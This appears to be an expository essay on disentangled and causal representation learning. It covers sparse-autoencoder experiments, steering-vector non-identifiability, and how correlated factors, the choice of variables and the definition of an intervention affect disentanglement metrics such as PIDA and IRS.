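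The theorem assumes that activations are a linear function of the concepts. It also requires that, for any concept, each of the other varying concepts changes in at least one pair where that concept stays fixed. The concepts may be correlated, and every pair may differ in most of them. Under these assumptions and some technical conditions, the latents match the changing concepts up to order and scale, and adding one latent's decoder direction to the activations changes exactly one concept. The guarantee does not cover concepts that always change together, as colour and gloss did in the repainting example. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues give sentiment and topic as a possible case in text.

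Mueller and colleagues say that this theory predicts the steady MCC of SSAEs at a correlation of 1. But at that correlation, science and positive sentiment always change together, so the theorem cannot guarantee that SSAEs will separate them.

In the original experiments on Gemma-2-2B, SSAEs had an MCC of 0.90 on simple word pairs with correlated concepts, compared with 0.58 for a published sparse autoencoder and 0.77 for a probe trained on labels. On a more realistic dataset about refusal, the SSAE scored 0.62, the published autoencoder 0.61 and the probe 0.90. The steering test compared the direction of the edited activations with that of activations from a text in which only the target concept had changed. This reflects side effects only indirectly, because it does not measure the other concepts individually.

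Mueller and colleagues found that SSAE features were less selective than Top-K features in all four comparisons, although only SSAEs have a theoretical guarantee. So either at least one of the theorem's conditions failed, or training did not find the solution the theorem describes. The theorem requires concepts to change by continuously varying amounts, which may not hold here because tense and voice each have only two values. Its assumption that activations are linear in the concepts may also have failed.

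MCC and steering accuracy also diverged in the SSAE experiments. Giving the autoencoder more latents than there were changing concepts lowered MCC substantially but made steering more accurate. Good control is therefore possible even with a low correlational score, and a high score does not guarantee it.

Successful steering does not identify a unique direction for a concept. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that, when the later layers are approximately linear, adding a direction that has no effect on their output to a steering vector leaves the result unchanged. For example, if the output depends only on the sum of two activation coordinates, a and b, then the edits (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, −1) all have the same effect because each raises the sum by 1. Someone who sees only the output cannot tell which edit matches how the model encodes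 the concept. Changing the concept in the input text could identify (1, 0) as the match, if doing so changes a but not b.

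## Does causal framing solve the correlated-factors problem or move it?

Causal definitions stop correlation from counting against a representation. In the example of foot length and height, exact copies of the two factors failed a test of statistical independence, while their rescaled sum and difference passed it. Under PIDA, the copies pass and the sum and difference fail, however strong the correlation.

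This works because the condition for zero disagreement, h(g_i, g_−i) = m(g_i), contains no probabilities. It restricts only the function from factors to latents, so photographing a different group of people cannot change whether the condition holds. Marconato and colleagues point out that factors can be both disentangled and correlated. A VAE whose independent prior leads it to mix correlated factors fails this condition, even though its latents look ideal by the standard of independence.

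The causal condition applies only after someone has listed the factors, and it does not provide a way to check a latent using correlated data. Causal framing may therefore have moved the correlated-factors problem to the data researchers need, their explanation of the correlation, or their choice of variables.

### Who can change one factor at a time?

Checking the condition requires observing a latent when its own factor stays fixed and another factor changes. Strongly correlated data contain few such cases. Li and colleagues sort the constraints that causal methods place on latents into four kinds, each of which relies on something that a single set of unlabelled, correlated images does not provide.

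| Constraint | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| Sparse mechanisms | The true factors have few causal links |
| Conditional priors | Each observation has a label, an environment or a time |
| Invariance | Some observations come in pairs or from several environments, and part of the representation stays the same across them |
| Structured decoder | Each group of latents produces its own part of the observation |

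Correlation also makes labels less useful. Suppose a height latent is a linear function of height and foot length plus some noise, and a researcher uses regression on labelled images to estimate how much foot length affects the latent. If the factors have correlation ρ, the number of images she needs for a given precision is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ²). A correlation of 0.8 requires 2.8 times as many images as no correlation, and a correlation of 0.99 requires 50 times as many. At a correlation of 1, she can't separate the effects of the two factors with any number of images. If she could set the factors independently, their natural correlation would not affect the number of images she needs.

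Defenders of the causal approach can reply that separating independent factors also requires extra information, since Locatello and colleagues proved that unlabelled images alone are not enough. Assuming independence does not remove this need, and the assumption is false when the factors are correlated.

This problem is more serious for some factors than for others. *Learning Disentangled Representations in the Imaging Domain* (Liu, Sanchez and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial on medical images, gives the example of a hospital known to use CT scanners, which links the type of scan to everything else particular to that hospital. If the hospital has no MRI scanner, its images cannot show how its patients would look in an MRI scan. Sending some patients to another hospital for an MRI would fill that gap, but there is no comparable way to vary a person's sex or race.

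The objection about access therefore applies to learning and testing, but not to the definition. The encoder determines whether a latent would stay the same if only the scanner changed, even if nobody has scanned a patient twice.

### A common cause or an effect?

Suter and colleagues attribute all correlation between factors to confounders. Most of the recovery theorems assume instead that it comes from effects of one factor on another, and they exclude hidden confounders. The two-printer and single-printer workshops produced identical data, and different causal explanations can likewise fit the same data on foot length and height. Three explanations fit a Gaussian distribution with correlation 0.8 equally well but predict different results under intervention. In the table, both factors have mean 0 and variance 1.

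| Explanation | Average foot length after setting height to 2 | Average height after setting foot length to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Foot length affects height | 0 | 1.6 |
| Height affects foot length | 1.6 | 0 |
| A common cause affects both | 0 | 0 |

The choice of explanation matters less for judging an encoder than it seems. A latent that copies height has zero PIDA under all three explanations, because fixing the height fixes the latent. A latent equal to height + 0.5 × foot length has a PIDA that depends on the explanation. When the height is set to 2, this latent averages 2 if the factors have a common cause and 2.8 if height affects foot length. Setting the foot length to 2 as well makes it 3. The disagreement is therefore 1 under the common-cause explanation and 0.2 under the other, both above zero.

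The usual estimator of IRS assumes that correlated factors share a common cause, so if height affects foot length, the estimator gives this mixed latent the wrong score. It still gives a perfect latent a score of 1 and the mixed one a lower score, provided that every combination of factor values occurs in the data and there is no noise. The cause of the correlation therefore affects how entangled a latent appears, but not whether it is entangled.

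Pairs of perfect interventions on every factor can recover the factors whatever the source of their correlation, but theorems with weaker intervention requirements generally assume a correct explanation of the correlation, or a causal graph that provides one. These theorems move the problem by replacing the assumption that the factors are independent with an assumption about why they are correlated. No experiment can make the old assumption true of correlated data, but a researcher can test the new one by intervening.

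Some relations between factors do prevent the test. Liu and colleagues give the example of a heart, whose presence causes the presence of its atria and ventricles. Removing the heart removes them too, so an atrium latent cannot be tested on a chest that has atria but no heart, even with better data.

### Height and width, or area and aspect ratio?

So far the list of factors has been fixed. Now suppose the images show plain rectangles, which can be described either by height and width or by area and aspect ratio (width divided by height). Each pair determines the other, and both allow every combination of positive values. The table shows what four actions in a drawing program do to a square.

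| Action | Height | Width | Area | Aspect ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 16 | 1 |
| Stretch upwards | 8 | 4 | 32 | 1/2 |
| Stretch sideways | 4 | 8 | 32 | 2 |
| Enlarge in proportion | 8 | 8 | 64 | 1 |
| Reshape at constant area | 8 | 2 | 16 | 1/4 |

Each stretch changes either the height or the width, but it changes both the area and the aspect ratio. Enlarging changes only the area and reshaping changes only the aspect ratio, but each changes both the height and the width.

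An encoder with one latent for height and one for width has zero PIDA if the factors are height and width. If the factors are area and aspect ratio, the same encoder is entangled, because holding the area at 16 and changing the aspect ratio from 1 to 1/4 moves the height latent from 4 to 8. An encoder with latents for area and aspect ratio would have zero PIDA for those factors but would be entangled if the factors were height and width.

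The recovery theorems do not determine which of the two descriptions to use. Suppose one laboratory collects datasets by setting height and width, and another by setting area and aspect ratio. If both collections meet a theorem's conditions, each laboratory recovers its own two factors up to permutation and elementwise transformation. But area is not a function of height alone or of width alone, so the laboratories' latents do not match even up to this ambiguity.

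Statistical independence would favor area and aspect ratio over height and width, but for a bad reason. The logarithm of a rectangle's area is the sum of the logarithms of its height and width, and the logarithm of its aspect ratio is their difference. If the logarithms of height and width are jointly Gaussian with equal variances and a correlation of 0.8, then area and aspect ratio are independent. But in the example of foot length and height, the same sum and difference counted as entangled. The two cases differ in what people can do. Someone can enlarge a rectangle with a single click, keeping its aspect ratio fixed, but no familiar action changes only the sum of someone's height and foot length.

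### When does an action count as an intervention?

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) makes the general argument behind such examples. An intervention is an operation in a mathematical model, so to get a prediction from the model, one needs a rule for which real-world actions count as which interventions. Researchers often leave this rule unstated.

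The paper opens with a dialogue that shows how the rule can go wrong. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar does something that sets B to 5, but A changes to 1. Sofia objects that he must have intervened on A as well. He keeps trying until B is 5 and A is unchanged, and she says this confirms her prediction. But she would have accepted only this result even if B had caused A.

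Jørgensen and colleagues call this rule circular. Under it, an action counts as an intervention only if it has the effect that the model predicts, so no experiment can refute a model that fits the ordinary data. They then list four reasonable requirements for a rule:

- An action that has exactly the effect the model gives for an intervention counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted effects.
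- Whether an action counts as a certain intervention does not depend on which other interventions the model includes.
- An action that creates dependencies missing from the causal graph does not count as an intervention.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a rule meeting all four requirements is the circular rule, at least for actions that change the distribution of the variables. To make testable predictions, a researcher has to give up one of the requirements. For instance, she could count any action that gives a variable its intended distribution as an intervention, even if the action also affects other variables. Jørgensen and colleagues call a model interventionally valid if its predictions hold for every action that the chosen rule counts as one of the model's interventions.

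They show with a numerical example that recovering the factors does not guarantee this. The example uses two unnamed Gaussian variables, but it also fits rectangles. Let A be the logarithm of a rectangle's height and B the logarithm of its width, each with mean 0 and variance 1 in the ordinary data. A designer chooses the height first and then a width that partly matches, so

B := 0.5 A + noise.

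| Action | Average of A | Average of B | Correlation | In the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Draw A from N(1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Draw B from N(1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Enlarge every rectangle | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | No |

If the mixing is linear, the theorem by Squires and colleagues implies that the three datasets are enough to recover A and B up to order and scale, along with the arrow from A to B. Suppose someone later enlarges the rectangles. This also gives A the distribution N(1, 1), so it counts as the intervention on A under the rule above. The recovered model predicts that B will average 0.5, but B averages 1. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that guaranteeing valid predictions requires assumptions about every action that might be available, not only those in the data.

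Enlarging a rectangle in a drawing program is obviously an intervention on both height and width, because the person clicking knows which tool she used. Jørgensen and colleagues accept that experimental protocols and background knowledge often settle which variables an action targets. They worry about cases without such knowledge, where the only reason for saying that an action had two targets is that the prediction failed.

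Another proposal is to count only the simplest action that achieves the intended change. In a study of how smoking affects the heart, participants who took up smoking would not count if they also started exercising, because they could have smoked without exercising. The measure of simplicity must come from outside the model, because defining the simplest action as the one that changes the fewest of the model's own variables would make the rule circular again. If the drawing program has a wheel for enlarging and a complicated menu for stretching, the simplest way to make a rectangle taller is to enlarge it, which also widens it, so the model of height and width fails.

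The argument is valid, but it applies to the causal model rather than the encoder. An encoder that recovered height and width still measures both correctly after the enlargement, and its latents still have zero PIDA with respect to those factors. The error was in predicting how the width would respond. The problem therefore matters for predicting the results of new actions, but not if the goal is only to measure height and width separately.

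Interventions on a language model can be well defined or ambiguous. Jørgensen and colleagues regard the activations of a neural network as an exception to the ambiguity, because the network is a program with a known causal graph and it is clear what setting an activation means. But to make a language model more honest, one could train it on people's ratings or against a set of written principles, and there is no shared understanding of whether these are the same intervention.

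### Do the available actions fix the variables?

Von Kügelgen and colleagues reply to worries about the choice of variables by saying that the factors are whatever the experimenter intervenes on. If a drawing program can only stretch rectangles, the factors are height and width. CITRIS takes a similar approach and recovers only the part of a factor that an intervention affects. Lippe and colleagues note that the causal graph can also depend on the interventions. With a soft intervention, for example, the recovered part keeps only those causes of the original factor whose influence the intervention changes.

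Available actions can rule out some variables. In an example that Jørgensen and colleagues take from Spirtes and Scheines (2004), a heart disease score rises by 2 for each unit of LDL cholesterol and falls by 1 for each unit of HDL cholesterol. In ordinary data, one more unit of total cholesterol (LDL plus HDL) goes with an average increase of 0.5 in the score. But raising the total by one unit through LDL raises the score by 2, and raising it through HDL lowers the score by 1.

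*Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* concludes that total cholesterol is unsuitable as a cause here, and notes that the ambiguity would remain even without confounding or random error. Jørgensen and colleagues make the stronger claim that if any action that produces the intended distribution counts as an intervention, no model of total cholesterol and heart disease makes valid predictions, whichever way the causal arrow points.

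Combining variables is sometimes the right choice, though. In another of their examples, two variables have equal effects on a third, and people can set either one or both. A model with all three variables is invalid by the same rule, because setting both variables also counts as setting one. Replacing the two variables with their sum makes the model valid. A model that used total cholesterol would likewise be valid if LDL and HDL had the same effect on the heart.

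The available actions can even determine which variable is the cause. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022), by Janzing and Mejia, considers averages over parts of a system. Suppose advertising affects sales in the north of a country, while sales determine the advertising budget in the south. If a company can intervene only in the north, raising average advertising raises average sales, but raising average sales does not affect average advertising. If it can intervene only in the south, the direction reverses. Janzing and Mejia conclude that the direction of causation depends on both the system and what people can do to it.

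The reply therefore works when the actions are few and known in advance. It fails when a program offers both stretching and enlarging, because no pair of variables in the table makes each action change only one variable. It can also fail when actions exclude each other. *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* gives the example of pressure and volume, which the laws of physics do not allow anyone to set at the same time. With a sealed cylinder of gas at a constant temperature, one can fix the piston and let the pressure adjust, or load the piston and let the volume adjust, but one cannot set both, as PIDA would require.

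Philosophers have debated the same issue about interventionism, James Woodward's theory that explains causation in terms of what would happen under interventions. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, Franklin-Hall (2016) argues that the theory lacks effective constraints on the choice of variables, so it either gives no grounds for preferring abstract explanations to detailed ones or goes too far in favoring abstract ones.

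*Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) takes the opposite view. Woodward originally defined causation relative to a chosen set of variables, but later dropped this relativity for the most general kind of cause. But if the theory is meant to help people reason about how they could manipulate things, its answers can reasonably depend on the variables they have chosen.

The second attitude seems right for disentanglement, but its drawback is that two people with different tools may need different representations of the same rectangles, with neither being the true one. Jørgensen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They define a causal representation as one that has an interventionally valid model, given a rule for interpreting actions, and many representations of the same data can meet this definition.

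The definition allows a representation that always equals 0, which resembles the useless latent with zero PIDA. The paper therefore suggests additional criteria, such as keeping most of the information in the data or being useful for a chosen task. These criteria come from the user's purposes, not from the causal structure of the data.

The causal definition is still an improvement on independence. A test of independence can favour height and width in one collection of pictures and area and aspect ratio in another, depending on which rectangles people happened to draw. Under the causal definition, the choice of factors depends on what people can change or want to change, which they can state in advance and defend.

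### Whose concepts?

Marconato and colleagues suggest a different basis for the choice. A representation's latents should match the concepts people already use, so that those people can understand it. In their model, a machine and a person observe the same image, and each has its own representation of it. The person's concepts may differ from the factors that produced the image. For example, few people understand the biological processes that make an apple look ripe, but almost everyone understands "red". A colour-blind person may also not distinguish wavelengths that affect the image.

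Marconato and colleagues describe the match between concepts and latents as a game with knobs. Each knob controls one of a person's concepts, and a display shows the machine's latents. If turning the "size" knob visibly moves one latent and no other knob moves it, the person can call that latent "size". The match is easiest to see if the latent's average moves in one direction as the knob turns, so they require this in addition to disentanglement.

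For a particular person and task, this can settle the choice that the images leave open. A picture framer needs height and width, while someone comparing televisions may think in terms of screen size and aspect ratio. But it does not produce a single correct list of factors, because people's concepts differ. Marconato and colleagues say that a doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial" to understand an explanation, but that word would make the explanation meaningless to a patient. They also warn that the labels in existing datasets may not mean what a particular expert means by the same words.

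Human concepts also bring back the question of what counts as an intervention. Marconato and colleagues say that redness, unlike the biology of ripening, is not a cause of the apple's appearance. Changing "red" could then mean ripening the apple, which would also make it softer and sweeter, or recolouring the photograph. A ripeness latent should change in the first case but not in the second. If nobody specifies the action and a researcher just compares red apples with green ones, the correlation between redness and ripeness affects the result again.

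An image editor can separate correlated concepts that are visible in a picture, since recolouring an apple leaves its shape unchanged. It helps less with a concept such as "healthy", which people infer from several visible properties at once. In either case, someone has to choose the concepts and the edits before anyone can measure disentanglement. The same encoder can have an IRS of 1 for the framer's factors and a much lower one for the television buyer's, so the score is hard to interpret without the list of factors.
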